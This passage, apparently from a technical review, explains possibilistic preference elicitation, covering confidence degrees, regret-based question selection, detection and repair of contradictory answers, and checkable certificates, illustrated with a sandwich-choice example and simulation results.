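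K also doesn't show whether the person made a mistake or the model is wrong. The person who wants the cheapest sandwich with a flavour score of at least 8 prefers fish to duck because fish is cheaper, and duck to ham because ham isn't tasty enough. These are the same two answers as in the example, but this person has made no mistake, and the weighted sum is the wrong model for them. The alarm is justified in both cases, but the accompanying distribution helps only the person in the example. It favours weights that make duck the best sandwich, while this person wants fish.

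### The case against probabilities and sets

A probability distribution over the weights can also tolerate wrong answers, but Destercke argues for possibilities because a learner needs to express four states of knowledge about a statement, and degrees between them: it is certainly true, it is certainly false, there is no information about it, or the information is contradictory. Probabilities express certainty and degrees well, but in Destercke's view they fail to express ignorance and contradiction.

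The usual way to express ignorance with probabilities is to give every candidate the same probability. Destercke's example has six candidate values for a weight: 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Three are above 0.55, so the probability that the weight is above 0.55 is 1/2. If the analyst adds 0.5 as a candidate, the probability falls to 3/7, although nobody has learned anything about the person. With possibilities, every candidate has a degree of 1 in both cases, so it remains fully possible, but not at all certain, that the weight is above 0.55.

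Dubois adds that equal probabilities can't distinguish ignorance from known randomness. A coin that thorough testing has shown to be fair and a coin that nobody has ever tossed both get 50%. In the Ellsberg paradox, though, many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a pattern that no single probability distribution can explain.

The argument about contradiction is that combining probabilities can hide a conflict between sources. The learner multiplies two distributions and rescales the result to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the total is below 1 even when the sources agree, so a low total doesn't by itself indicate a conflict. After rescaling, the total is always 1, so it can't indicate one either. Destercke's example combines "I'm pretty sure the weight is above 0.5", entered as a probability of 0.9, with "I think it is not far from 0.5". The second statement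 doesn't favour either side of 0.5, yet the probability that the weight is above 0.5 rises to 0.92.

Sets have the opposite weakness. They can express ignorance with the full set and contradiction with the empty set, but they cannot express degrees of confidence, so "pretty sure" has to be recorded as "certain". In the same example, Destercke compares two ways of travelling to Brussels and asks whether one is better than the other by more than 0.1. With sets, the answer is only that it might be, whereas a possibility distribution gives the statement a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 0.5.

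### How strong the case is

The claim about ignorance seems right, but the starting distribution usually has less influence on the result as informative answers accumulate. It could still affect the recommendation when the learner can ask only a few questions, which is common in practice.

*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) shows that probabilistic learners can handle contradictory answers in problems with very many alternatives. They can also detect misfit by calculating how probable the answers were before rescaling the probabilities. The claim about contradiction is therefore too strong if it means that a probabilistic learner can't detect misfit.

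In the sandwich example, translating the confidence degrees into error rates as above gives the first answer a 15% chance of being wrong and the second a 5% chance. Even the best-fitting weights then give this pair of answers a probability of only 14%, compared with 81% for two answers that fit the same weights. The gap is a clear sign that the two answers conflict. The learner also recovers from the mistake. If every w was equally likely at the start, the probability that w is at least 0.7 is 60% after the two answers.

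The probabilistic check takes more work because the learner needs a baseline for the probability. Fifteen answers with an error rate of 15% have a probability of at most 9%, even if they agree perfectly. K needs no baseline because it is 0 whenever some weights fit all the answers.

On the other hand, a learner with an explicit error rate can estimate how many contradictions to expect. A person who gets 15% of answers wrong makes about two mistakes in 15 questions, so some contradiction is likely even if the weighted sum describes their preferences perfectly. With the product and a fixed α of 0.7, K is 0.7 if the best weights contradict one answer and 0.91 if they contradict two. The theory doesn't determine which of these values should worry the analyst. A probabilistic learner, by contrast, can check whether the person contradicts themselves more often than their error rate predicts.

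Destercke mentions richer Bayesian models as one way to patch the probabilistic approach and concedes several limits of possibility theory:

- If a statement has any necessity at all, its possibility must be 1. The learner can therefore express "at least 70% certain" or "at most 30% possible", but not "between 40% and 60%".
- It can't faithfully express that one statement is at least as probable as another.
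- It doesn't include probability as a special case. If records show that 60% of earlier customers cared more about flavour than price, the learner can't use that figure as it stands.
- Its notion of contradiction, which comes from logic, is very strict.

The last limit is easiest to see by reading confidence degrees as minimum probabilities, which is legitimate as long as the answers don't conflict. In the sandwich example, w would have to be at most 2/3 with a probability of at least 0.7, and at least 0.7 with a probability of at least 0.9. The two minimum probabilities add up to 1.6, so no probability distribution satisfies both. If the person had given both answers with a confidence of only 0.4, the minimum probabilities would add up to 0.8 and be compatible, but K would still be 0.4.

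Possibilities are a natural choice when the learner starts with no data about other people and the worst-case guarantees of the set-based method should still hold when the answers agree. If the learner has good data on other people or on how often they make mistakes, probabilities use that information better.

### Where the confidence degree comes from

Dubois notes that anyone who uses numerical possibilities must explain where the numbers come from. The most direct source is the person. Adam describes asking the person or an expert for a number, where 1 means they are fully certain and 0 means they can't compare the two alternatives. The person could also choose a phrase from a short list, and the learner would convert it into a number.

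Destercke expects that asking people to state their confidence in each answer will add little mental effort, but the evidence so far comes from simulations, so nobody knows how well stated confidence would match actual reliability. A wrong answer given with full confidence (α = 1) does the most damage, because it permanently excludes the true weights.

The analyst can instead set one value, α, for all answers, which requires no effort from the person. Adam and Destercke suggest combining a fixed value with a simple T-norm such as the minimum, mainly to detect contradictions. The minimum doesn't help the learner recover from them. It gives a weight the degree 1 − α whether the weight contradicts one answer or several. Once no weight agrees with all the answers, all weights have the same degree, and the learner has no more information about them than before the first question. With the product,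 a fixed α makes weights more plausible the fewer answers they contradict.

A third reading, the betting interpretation that Dubois describes, defines α, the certainty of a statement, as the highest price the person would pay for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the statement is true. The standard Bayesian version also requires them to be willing to sell the ticket at that price, but this one doesn't. Someone who is 0.7 certain that they prefer fish would pay up to 70 cents for the ticket but might refuse to sell it for less than the full euro, and the gap between the two prices represents what they don't know.

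Destercke applies this idea to trades between alternatives. It gives α a precise meaning, but it would be awkward to use as a question. No independent party can settle a bet on someone's true preference, and naming prices is much harder than choosing an alternative.

### The earlier version with belief functions

The possibilistic method simplifies an earlier one from *Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019), which uses *belief functions*. These distribute a total *mass* of 1 over sets of weights instead of single weights. An answer with confidence α puts mass α on the set of weights that agree with it and the remaining 1 − α on the set of all weights. For one answer, this is equivalent to the possibility distribution above.

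To combine two answers, the learner pairs each set from the first with each set from the second, multiplies their masses and assigns the result to the weights that the two sets share. The two sandwich answers give four sets:

| Set of weights | Calculation | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| None (the answers conflict) | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Up to 2/3 | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 and above | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
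| All weights | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |

The mass on the empty set measures the conflict. Here it is 0.63, slightly below the K of 0.7. Like K, it is 0 if some weights fit all the answers. For each w, adding the masses of all the sets that contain it gives the same degree as the product T-norm: 0.1 for weights up to 2/3, 0.03 for those between 2/3 and 0.7, and 0.3 for the rest.

Combining answers this way assumes that they are independent. Guillot and Destercke consider this assumption reasonable because people are unlikely to see what their answers imply about the weights, but they warn against asking the same question twice within a short time.

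Tests of the conflict measure used simulated people, with 100 runs for each confidence level. Conflict rose quickly when the person answered at random, and it behaved similarly when the person followed a weighted sum but made occasional mistakes. The measure therefore detected a problem without showing whether the model was wrong or the person had made mistakes.

The main disadvantage of belief functions is the amount of computation they need. Each answer can double the number of sets, so ten answers can produce 1,024 and 20 answers more than a million. The sets are all made up of the same small regions between the cuts, so the learner can find the worst case in each region once and reuse it, instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each set. With four criteria there are three free weights, and 20 cuts divide the possible weights into at most 1,351 regions. This saving disappears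 for models with many parameters, such as the full Choquet integral, where Guillot and Destercke expect to need approximations.

The possibilistic version can use the same regions and usually involves far fewer sets, because its cuts are nested. When answers are combined with the minimum, the number of distinct cuts is at most one more than the number of different confidence degrees. If the person chooses from "unsure", "fairly sure" and "certain", there are never more than four cuts, however many questions the person answers.

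## Choosing comparisons with possibilistic regret

A possibility distribution records how plausible each set of weights still is. The learner must use it to choose a recommendation and a next question, so Adam and Destercke calculate ordinary regret on each cut of the distribution and average the results.

### Averaging regret over the cuts

List the different degrees that the weights have, from highest to lowest, as β₁ = 1, β₂, …, βₙ, and set βₙ₊₁ = 0. Write Cᵢ for the cut at level βᵢ. Each cut counts in proportion to the gap between its level and the next one down. These gaps add up to 1, so the results are averages:

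- possibilistic pairwise regret: EPMR(x, y) = sum over i of (βᵢ − βᵢ₊₁) × PMR(x, y; Cᵢ)
- possibilistic maximum regret: EMR(x) = sum over i of (βᵢ − βᵢ₊₁) × MR(x; Cᵢ)
- possibilistic minimax regret: mEMR = min over x of EMR(x)

If the person is completely certain of every answer, the only degrees are 1 and 0. The feasible set is then the only relevant cut, and the formulas give ordinary minimax regret.

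For example, the person with a weight of 0.9 on flavour wrongly says, with a confidence of 0.7, that they prefer fish to duck. The cut at level 1 contains the weights up to 2/3, and the cut at level 0.3 contains all the weights. The first cut counts for 0.7 and the second for 0.3.

| Recommended | Maximum regret for w up to 2/3 | Maximum regret for all w | Possibilistic maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
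| Cheese | 0.67 | 5 | 1.97 |
| Duck | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |

Cheese has the lowest figure, 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.97, so the learner recommends cheese.

The average also has a probabilistic meaning. Suppose we know only that w has at least a 70% chance of being at most 2/3. The worst probability distribution for cheese puts 70% on w = 2/3, where cheese loses 0.67, and 30% on w = 1, where it loses 5. The expected loss is again 1.97. As long as the answers don't contradict each other, possibilistic maximum regret is the highest expected loss under any probability distribution compatible with the possibilities, so it combines worst-case and average-case reasoning.

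### The possibilistic current solution strategy

Adam and Destercke choose questions with an adapted version of the current solution strategy:

1. Start with a possibility of 1 for every set of weights.
2. Recommend the alternative with the lowest possibilistic maximum regret.
3. Find the rival with the highest possibilistic pairwise regret against this recommendation.
4. Ask the person to compare the two, and attach a confidence degree to the answer.
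5. Combine the answer with the earlier ones using a T-norm, such as the minimum or the product.
6. Return to step 2 unless one of three stopping conditions holds: the degree of inconsistency has risen above a chosen limit, the learner has asked the maximum number of questions, or possibilistic minimax regret has fallen below a chosen tolerance.

Steps 2 and 3 use different averages because the worst rival can change from one cut to another. In the table above, cheese's worst rival is ham on the smaller cut and duck on the larger one. A question needs a single rival, so step 3 averages the regret against each rival separately.

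### The sandwich example with one mistake

After the same wrong answer, the set-based learner asks about cheese and ham, then stops and recommends ham. It computes a regret of 0, but the true regret is 2.

The possibilistic learner instead asks the person to compare cheese with duck, because its pairwise regret for cheese is highest against duck, at 1.73, compared with 1.13 against fish and 1.07 against ham. Most of the 1.73 comes from the larger cut. Because the first answer is in doubt, that cut still contains the weights near 1, which make duck much better than cheese.

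The person truthfully chooses duck, which implies that w is at least 9/14, or about 0.643. The table shows the learner's progress from there, with a confidence of 0.7 for every answer and the minimum as the T-norm. The first question comes from the paper's example, whereas the strategy would have started with ham against duck.

| Latest answer | Weights with possibility 1 | Recommendation | Computed regret | True regret | Next question |
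|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | ham | 3 | 2 | fish or duck |
| Fish over duck (wrong) | 0 to 0.667 | cheese | 1.97 | 3.6 | cheese or duck |
| Duck over cheese | 0.643 to 0.667 | ham | 0.9 | 2 | ham or duck |
| Duck over ham | none | ham | 0.9 | 2 | (stop) |

The third answer requires w to be at least 0.7, which contradicts the first. Every weight now disagrees with at least one answer, so combining the answers with the minimum gives every weight a possibility of 0.3. The degree of inconsistency is 0.7, and the learner stops if its limit on inconsistency is lower.

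So both learners recommend ham, and the person loses 2 points either way. The possibilistic learner also gives a warning, but it can't locate the mistake.

The product does better here. It leaves a possibility of 0.3 for weights that contradict one answer and 0.09 for those that contradict two. The most plausible weights are those between 0.643 and 0.667, which make ham the best sandwich, and those from 0.7 up, which make duck the best. The learner recommends fish as a compromise, although fish is never the best, and the true regret falls to 1.4. If its limit on inconsistency allowed it to continue, it would ask about fish and duck again, and a correct answer this time would lead it to recommend duck.

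### What happens while the answers agree

Adam and Destercke prove two propositions about possibilistic regret. The first is that it never rises from one question to the next as long as some weights agree with all the answers. A new answer can shrink the cuts but never enlarge them, so the earlier proof for minimax regret applies to each cut, and the average over the cuts can't rise either.

The second proposition compares a possibilistic learner, which has confidence degrees below 1, with a set-based learner that has asked the same questions and treats the same answers as certain. The possibilistic minimax regret of the first is never lower than the ordinary minimax regret of the second, because the cut at level 1 is the feasible set and all the other cuts contain it, so their worst cases are at least as bad. In the example, after the first answer, the set-based learner's regret is 0.67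 and the possibilistic learner's is 1.97.

If all the person's answers are correct and the preference model fits, the true weights belong to every cut. Possibilistic regret is then an upper bound on the person's true loss, but a looser one than minimax regret.

This caution can lead to extra questions. Suppose the person with w = 0.9 answers everything correctly. The set-based learner asks about ham and duck, gets the answer "duck" and stops with zero regret. The possibilistic learner also recommends duck after this answer, but it computes a regret of 2.7, because duck could still be 9 points worse than cheese if the answer was wrong.

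It then asks about cheese and duck. The person chooses duck, as their first answer implied. Under the minimum, this answer has no effect, so the computed regret stays at 2.7 and the strategy selects the same question again. This would repeat until a limit on the number of questions ended the session. According to Adam and Destercke's 2022 slides, the learner in their experiments also stopped when regret no longer decreased, which avoids this loop.

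Under the product, the second answer supports the first, and the computed regret falls from 2.7 to 0.93. The learner then asks about ham and duck again, and another "duck" lowers the regret to 0.28, although a repeated answer is hardly independent evidence.

If a learner uses the minimum and every answer has a confidence of α, no weight's possibility can fall below 1 − α. The cut at that level therefore always contains all the weights, and computed regret can never fall below 1 − α times its starting value. With α = 0.7, this limit is 30%, so a learner that stops only when regret falls to 10% of its starting value would never stop.

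### What is left of the guarantee after a mistake

Adam and Destercke's claim that their approach keeps the guarantees of the set-based method without needing its strong assumptions is only partly right. Their method can run without those assumptions, and it gives sensible results when they fail. But the limit on the person's loss still depends on correct answers, and Adam and Destercke acknowledge that the connection with real regret "is lost once errors happen".

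In the example, the limit fails after the first answer, when the computed regret is 1.97 and the true regret is 3.6. No contradiction has appeared at that point, so the learner has no sign that the computed regret is too low.

If the answers contradict each other, no weights agree with all of them, so the cut at level 1 is empty and regret on it has no natural value. Adam and Destercke set this regret to 0 so that the process converges. In the example, the empty cut counts for 0.7 of the average and contributes nothing, so the average regret is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Averaging over only the cuts that still contain weights would give 3, the same regret as before the first question. This describes the situation better, because all the weights are equally plausible again.

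So the learner should not use computed regret alone to decide when to stop. After a contradiction, computed regret can be low because the recommendation is good or because most of the average comes from empty cuts. The learner needs the separate limit on inconsistency to tell these cases apart.

A weaker guarantee holds even when the person makes mistakes. If the true weights have possibility p, they belong to all the cuts up to level p, which make up a share p of the average. The true regret is therefore at most the recommendation's possibilistic maximum regret divided by p. At the end of the example, p is 0.3 and the possibilistic maximum regret is 0.9, so the limit is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the true regret of 2 is within it.

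Under the minimum with a fixed α, however, this limit is never lower than the minimax regret before any questions, because of the floor described above. This is reasonable, since the answers can't guarantee anything if any number of them may be wrong.

The product can give a useful limit on the loss if we assume a maximum number of mistakes. With α = 0.7 and at most one wrong answer, p is at least 0.3. For the person who answered three questions correctly, the limit is 0.28 / 0.3, or about 0.93 points, compared with the 3 points they could have lost at the start. Allowing for each additional mistake makes the limit more than three times as large.

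### Computing time

The amount of computation depends on the T-norm. Under the minimum, a cut contains the weights that agree with all the answers above a certain confidence. The cut is therefore a convex polyhedron, like a feasible set, and linear programming can be applied to it directly.

With 30 alternatives, the learner solves up to 870 linear programs per cut. If α is the same for every answer, there are only two cuts, and one of them always contains all the weights. The learner can calculate regret on that cut once and reuse the result, so each later question takes about as much computation as in the set-based method.

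Checking for contradictions is also quick under the minimum. Gaudillier, Belahcène and colleagues (2025), in *Théorie des possibilités et modèles numériques linéaires pour l'inférence sur une base*, prove that computing the degree of inconsistency takes polynomial time when the preference model is linear. One linear program determines whether any weights satisfy all the answers above a given confidence. A binary search finds the level at which the answers start to conflict, so 15 different confidence degrees require only about four such checks.

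Under the product, cuts can have gaps. At the end of the sandwich example, the cut at level 0.3 is two separate intervals, 0.643 to 0.667 and 0.7 to 1. In general, each cut is made up of cells, the small regions used in the belief-function method, and the learner takes the largest worst case among the cells in the cut.

With four criteria, the number of cells after 15 questions is at most

1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576.

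That is far below the 32,768 possible patterns of 15 answers. The learner can also reuse most earlier results, because the fifteenth question splits at most 106 of the 470 cells that may exist by then.

For a fixed number of criteria, the number of cells grows polynomially with the number of questions, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of criteria. With ten criteria, 15 questions can produce 27,824 cells, almost as many as there are answer patterns. Adam and Destercke therefore describe exact computation as practical only with few criteria and few questions.

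For larger problems, the paper suggests ignoring cuts that have very little weight in the average. With the product and α = 0.7, the cuts have levels of 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, and the first five have 99.8% of the weight. Leaving out the other cuts causes only a small error unless regret on them is very large.

### How confidence and the T-norm affect speed

Adam and Destercke tested the method on simulated people choosing among 30 alternatives. Each alternative had random scores between 0 and 1 on four criteria, and each result was an average over 200 runs. The simulated people compared alternatives by a weighted sum of these scores, with weights drawn so that one or two criteria usually dominated.

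In the first experiment, every answer was correct. Computed regret fell faster when confidence was higher, and fastest under complete certainty, which is the set-based method. With α fixed at 0.6, the minimum was the slowest of the three T-norms, and the product was almost as fast as the Łukasiewicz T-norm.

The floor explains much of the minimum's slowness, since at α = 0.6 its computed regret can't fall below 40% of the starting value. The small gap between the other two is also unsurprising, because a weight that contradicts two answers gets a possibility of 0.16 under the product and 0 under the Łukasiewicz T-norm, which makes little difference to an average. These results measure computed regret, so they don't show that the minimum led to worse recommendations.

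Adam and Destercke conclude that the product is sufficient and the minimum may be overcautious. But they also point out that the faster the doubtful weights lose their possibility, the less likely the learner is to ask a question that would reveal a mistake.

### Simulations with mistaken answers

In the second experiment, the simulated people answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, and the learner used the product. Each run ended after 15 questions, or earlier if computed regret reached zero or a contradiction occurred. The table shows the average true regret of the final recommendation, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1.

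| Confidence degree used by the learner | Average true regret | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (set-based method) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

With α = 0.7, the value that matches the simulated error rate, the loss was 58% lower than for the set-based method. The result with α = 0.5 was practically the same, so underestimating the person's reliability did not visibly worsen the recommendation. Overestimating it with α = 0.9 did worsen the recommendation. The loss was then only 23% lower than for the set-based method, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

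Destercke describes a similar pattern in 100 simulations, where overconfidence does limited damage and underconfidence slows convergence slightly. An analyst who doesn't know how reliable a person is should therefore probably choose a low confidence value. This raises the computed regret, so a learner that stops when regret falls to a fixed tolerance would ask more questions.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better questions and how much from stopping earlier. A set-based learner that follows the current solution strategy never encounters a contradiction, so it continues until it has asked 15 questions or reached zero regret, though its true regret may be rising. The possibilistic learner stops as soon as a contradiction appears, in some cases after the third question.

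Adam and Destercke explain the gain this way in their slides, writing that the possibilistic learner "stops before being too away from the right model". A shorter French paper, *Élicitation possibiliste de préférences avec un regret Minimax* (Adam and Destercke, 2021), reports on 100 simulations in which true regret rose under the set-based method and levelled off under the possibilistic one. Some levelling-off is to be expected if many runs have already ended and their recommendations no longer change.

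A fairer test would stop a set-based learner after the same number of questions as the possibilistic learner and compare their recommendations. If the losses were similar, the benefit would come from detecting contradictions, and adding a few questions that check earlier answers could provide the same benefit more simply. The 2021 experiments also don't include a probabilistic learner, so they support the possibilistic method as an improvement on the set-based approach but not as an alternative to Bayesian methods.

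*Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (Adam and Destercke, 2023) reports an even larger difference in a later simulation, with an average loss of 0.125 for the set-based method and 0.037 for the possibilistic one. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the later simulation, like the earlier ones, uses artificial people. Real people may make most of their mistakes when two alternatives are almost equally good, and these mistakes lead to little loss. They may also repeat the same mistake, which would produce fewer contradictions than random errors do. Destercke acknowledged in 2026 that the evidence was still synthetic.

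### Detecting the wrong kind of preference model

A contradiction can also mean that the preference model doesn't fit. In a third experiment, the learner assumed a weighted sum, but none of the three groups of simulated people used one. The first group answered at random, the second followed an ordered weighted average that put most of the weight on an alternative's worst score, and the third followed ordered weighted averages with random weights. The learner again used the product with α = 0.7, but this time it continued after a contradiction.

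Inconsistency rose clearly for the random answers and for the people who cared mostly about the worst score. It took longer to appear for the random ordered weighted averages. Adam and Destercke suggest this is because these averages resemble a weighted sum, since most of them are close to a plain average of the scores.

The simulated people in this experiment also gave random answers 30% of the time, so their mistakes must have caused some of the inconsistency. The wrong model accounts only for the inconsistency beyond what the same mistakes would produce under the right model. A learner questioning a real person would not have this baseline.

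The 2023 simulations used people whose preferences could involve complex interactions between criteria, such as those a Choquet integral can represent, and a learner that assumed few or no such interactions. The learner detected an inconsistency in 8% of runs after 5 answers, 30% after 10 and 40% after 15. Adam and Destercke say it found none in the remaining 60% because those people's preferences didn't actually involve complex interactions.

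The losses support this explanation, since most of the undetected misfits did little harm to the recommendation. In the poster that accompanied the 2023 paper, the average loss was 0.095 in runs where the learner detected the wrong model and 0.009 in runs where it did not. When the true and assumed models were of two different kinds, both without interactions, the averages were 0.103 and 0.024.

The low rate after five answers is still a problem for anyone who wants a short session. The possibilistic strategy looks for large regrets, and asks questions that could expose a contradiction only as a side effect. *Stratégies d'auto détection de modèles erronés en élicitation de données personnalisées* (2025), a project description from the French computer science laboratory LIAS, lists as an open problem finding a better strategy that divides its questions between improving the recommendation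 and exposing a bad model early. Each question meant to expose a bad model would lengthen the session for people whose answers and model were fine.

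## Repairing contradictory answers and the cost of reasoning from them

A learner that stops at the first contradiction loses the chance to ask more questions, and its recommendation may depend on a wrong answer. *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (Adam and Destercke, 2022) proposes repairing the contradiction and then continuing. The learner can drop some answers, assume that only a certain number are correct, switch to another preference model or consult the person again.

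Dropping an answer makes sense only if answers can be wrong. In their 2025 paper on possibility theory and linear models, Gaudillier and colleagues point out that earlier set-based methods also removed answers to restore consistency, even though they treated every answer as certain. Confidence degrees provide a basis for choosing which answer to drop.

### Which answers to keep

Suppose the person with a weight of 0.9 on flavour gives these three answers:

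- fish over duck (a mistake), with a confidence of 0.7, so w is at most 0.667
- duck over cheese, with a confidence of 0.8, so w is at least 0.643
- duck over ham, with a confidence of 0.9, so w is at least 0.7

The answers about fish and ham contradict each other. The simplest repair is to drop the least certain answers, one at a time, until the rest are consistent.

The *k-out-of-n* rule keeps all the weights that agree with at least k of the n answers, on the assumption that at least k are correct. It doesn't require identifying which ones.

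The learner can also keep a *maximal coherent subset*, which is a set of answers that a single set of weights can satisfy, but where adding any other answer would cause a contradiction. There are two such subsets here.

| Repair | Remaining weights | Recommendation | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the least certain answer | 0.7 to 1 | duck | 0 |
| Trust any two of the three | 0.643 to 0.667, and 0.7 to 1 | duck | 0 |
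| Keep the answers about fish and cheese | 0.643 to 0.667 | ham | 2 |
| Keep the answers about cheese and ham | 0.7 to 1 | duck | 0 |

Under the k-out-of-n rule, the learner recommends duck because duck can lose at most 0.57 on the remaining weights, while ham can lose 3. To choose k, the learner can start with k equal to n, the total number of answers, and lower it until some weights remain. This gives the smallest possible number of mistakes, here one, but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

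Dropping the least certain answer works only if people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. If the person had given the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95, the learner would have dropped duck over cheese first, which doesn't resolve the contradiction, and then duck over ham. It would then have recommended cheese, leaving this person 3.6 points worse off.

The size of a group isn't a reliable guide either. Adam and Destercke give an example with three correct and three incorrect answers, which form four maximal groups. Three groups contain three answers each, and the largest contains four, so it must include at least one incorrect answer.

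### Finding the consistent groups

Twenty answers have more than a million possible subsets. In *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, Destercke and Antoine say that finding the maximal coherent subsets is NP-hard in general.

Each answer agrees with a set of weights, which Adam and Destercke approximate with two boxes, one inside the set and one around it. Boxes have a common point exactly when their ranges overlap on every axis, so the learner only has to compare intervals, which is fast. The result is approximate because two outer boxes can overlap even when the sets inside them don't.

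An exact search is practical when there are few criteria. The answers divide the possible weights into regions, at most 1,351 for four criteria and 20 answers. Apart from exact ties, any weights that satisfy a group of answers lie in one of these regions. The learner can list the answers that each region satisfies and discard any list contained in a longer one.

Finding one maximal group is easy for any number of criteria. The learner goes through the answers from most to least certain and keeps each one consistent with those already kept, which takes one linear program per answer. Finding all the maximal groups, or the best one, is difficult.

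### How well repair works in simulations

*Handling inconsistency in (numerical) preferences using possibility theory* (Adam and Destercke, 2024) applies such repairs to possibilistic answers. Destercke presented results from 100 simulations in which the learner received 20 answers all at once.

| Repair | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| k-out-of-n | 0.130 |
| Most certain consistent group | 0.046 |
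| Best consistent group | 0.007 |

Destercke's slides don't define the naive correction. The best consistent group can't be used as a method, because identifying it requires knowing the person's true preferences. Its results probably also overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because if many groups recommend different alternatives, one of them may be right by luck.

Choosing the most certain group did best among the usable methods, with a loss about 65% lower than that of k-out-of-n. This advantage will carry over to real people only if their stated confidence reflects how reliable their answers are.

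The table doesn't show whether repair helps. The 2023 poster by Adam and Destercke lists the same four figures and the two unrepaired results reported earlier, 0.125 for the set-based method and 0.037 for the possibilistic one. If all six came from the same experiment, every usable repair would have done worse than the possibilistic learner without repair, and k-out-of-n would have been no better than treating every answer as certain.

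But the two unrepaired results probably come from incremental sessions, in which the learner chose each question based on the earlier answers. Destercke's talk presents the incremental results separately and leaves both figures out of the repair table. A fair test would give the same 20 answers to learners with and without repair.

Adam concludes only that, in the thesis experiments, methods that reason from contradictory answers improved the recommendations, and that the repair rules gave information about which answers were wrong, or at least how many.

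### Drawing conclusions despite a contradiction

Sometimes the learner only needs to know whether one alternative is better than another. Gaudillier and colleagues determine how much computation this takes when the preference model is linear in its weights. Their example has four alternatives scored on three criteria.

| Score on | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
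| Criterion 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Criterion 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The person makes two statements about the criteria:

1. Criterion 1 counts at least as much as criterion 2, with a certainty of 0.9. This means w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.
2. Criterion 3 counts at least as much as criterion 1, with a certainty of 0.8. This means w₃ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The value of a minus the value of d is 6w₁ − 7w₂ + w₃. To test whether a is at least as good as d, the learner adds the opposite assumption, that d is better, and checks whether any weights still fit. None do, so a is at least as good as d. This conclusion has a certainty of 0.8, because a conclusion is only as certain as the least certain statement it depends on.

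The person then says, with a certainty of 0.7, that they prefer c to b. This third statement means −2w₁ + 3w₂ − 3w₃ ≥ 0. No weights satisfy all three statements, but any two are consistent.

| Statements kept | Weights that satisfy them (example) | Conclusion about a and d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | a over d, certainty 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | d over a, certainty 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | undecided |

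The amount of computation depends on what the learner wants to know.

| Task | Computation |
|---|---|
| Check whether all the statements are consistent | one linear program |
| Find the degree of inconsistency with n confidence levels | about log₂ n linear programs |
| Draw a conclusion from the statements above that degree | one more linear program |
| Find out whether any consistent group supports a conclusion | NP-complete |

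To check consistency, the linear program maximizes the sum of the weights while satisfying every statement. If the sum can't exceed zero, the statements contradict each other. In propositional logic, where statements combine simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", even this check is computationally hard.

The degree of inconsistency in the example is 0.7. A cautious learner ignores every statement with a certainty of 0.7 or less. This leaves statements 1 and 2, from which it concludes that a is at least as good as d. This method is fast and never supports two opposite conclusions.

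The cautious learner discards sound statements along with doubtful ones, which is called the drowning effect. Suppose the person also says, with a certainty of 0.6, that criterion 3 counts at least twice as much as criterion 1. This is consistent with statements 1 and 2, and it implies that b is at least as good as a. The cautious learner ignores this statement because 0.6 is below 0.7, so it can't rank a and b.

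Going through the statements in order of certainty, as described above, avoids this loss. The learner keeps statements 1, 2 and 4 and rejects statement 3. *A Possibilistic Analysis of Inconsistency* explores another remedy, which is to use statements below the degree of inconsistency when they have safe support.

A bolder learner accepts a conclusion if any consistent group of statements supports it. In the example, it accepts both "a over d" and "d over a". It can choose between them by comparing the least certain statement behind each, which favours "a over d" by 0.8 to 0.7.

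Checking a proposed group is quick, but finding one can be very hard. Gaudillier and colleagues prove this by showing that a method for finding such groups could also solve vertex cover, a known hard problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Their proof uses a separate weight for every point and link, so it concerns problems with many unknown weights. With few criteria, the learner can search the regions between the cuts instead.

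Accepting a conclusion only if every maximal group supports it is safer but often too strict, and here it leaves a and d unranked. Konieczny, Marquis and Vesic (2018) show that reasoning from a selection of the maximal groups allows stronger conclusions than reasoning from all of them.

### Certificates that a person can check

A person has little reason to trust a conclusion just because a linear program produced it. Gaudillier and colleagues therefore attach a *certificate*, a short calculation that anyone can check. For "a over d", it multiplies statement 1 by 7 and adds statement 2:

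7(w₁ − w₂) + (w₃ − w₁) = 6w₁ − 7w₂ + w₃.

If the statements are true, neither term on the left is negative, so the right side isn't either, and a is at least as good as d. *Farkas' lemma*, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such non-negative multipliers exist whenever a linear conclusion follows from consistent linear statements. The calculation may also use the fact that no weight is negative, as in the earlier inference from "ham over duck" to "ham over fish".

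A certificate can also prove a contradiction. Multiplying the three statements by 7, 4 and 2 and adding them gives

−w₁ − w₂ − 2w₃ ≥ 0,

which is impossible because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Multipliers alone don't prove a conclusion when the statements may conflict. Multiplying the three statements by 10, 2 and 1 and adding 2w₃ also gives 6w₁ − 7w₂ + w₃, but this proves nothing because no weights satisfy all three statements. Gaudillier and colleagues therefore add an example of weights that satisfy every statement used in the calculation. For the valid certificate, these weights could be 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

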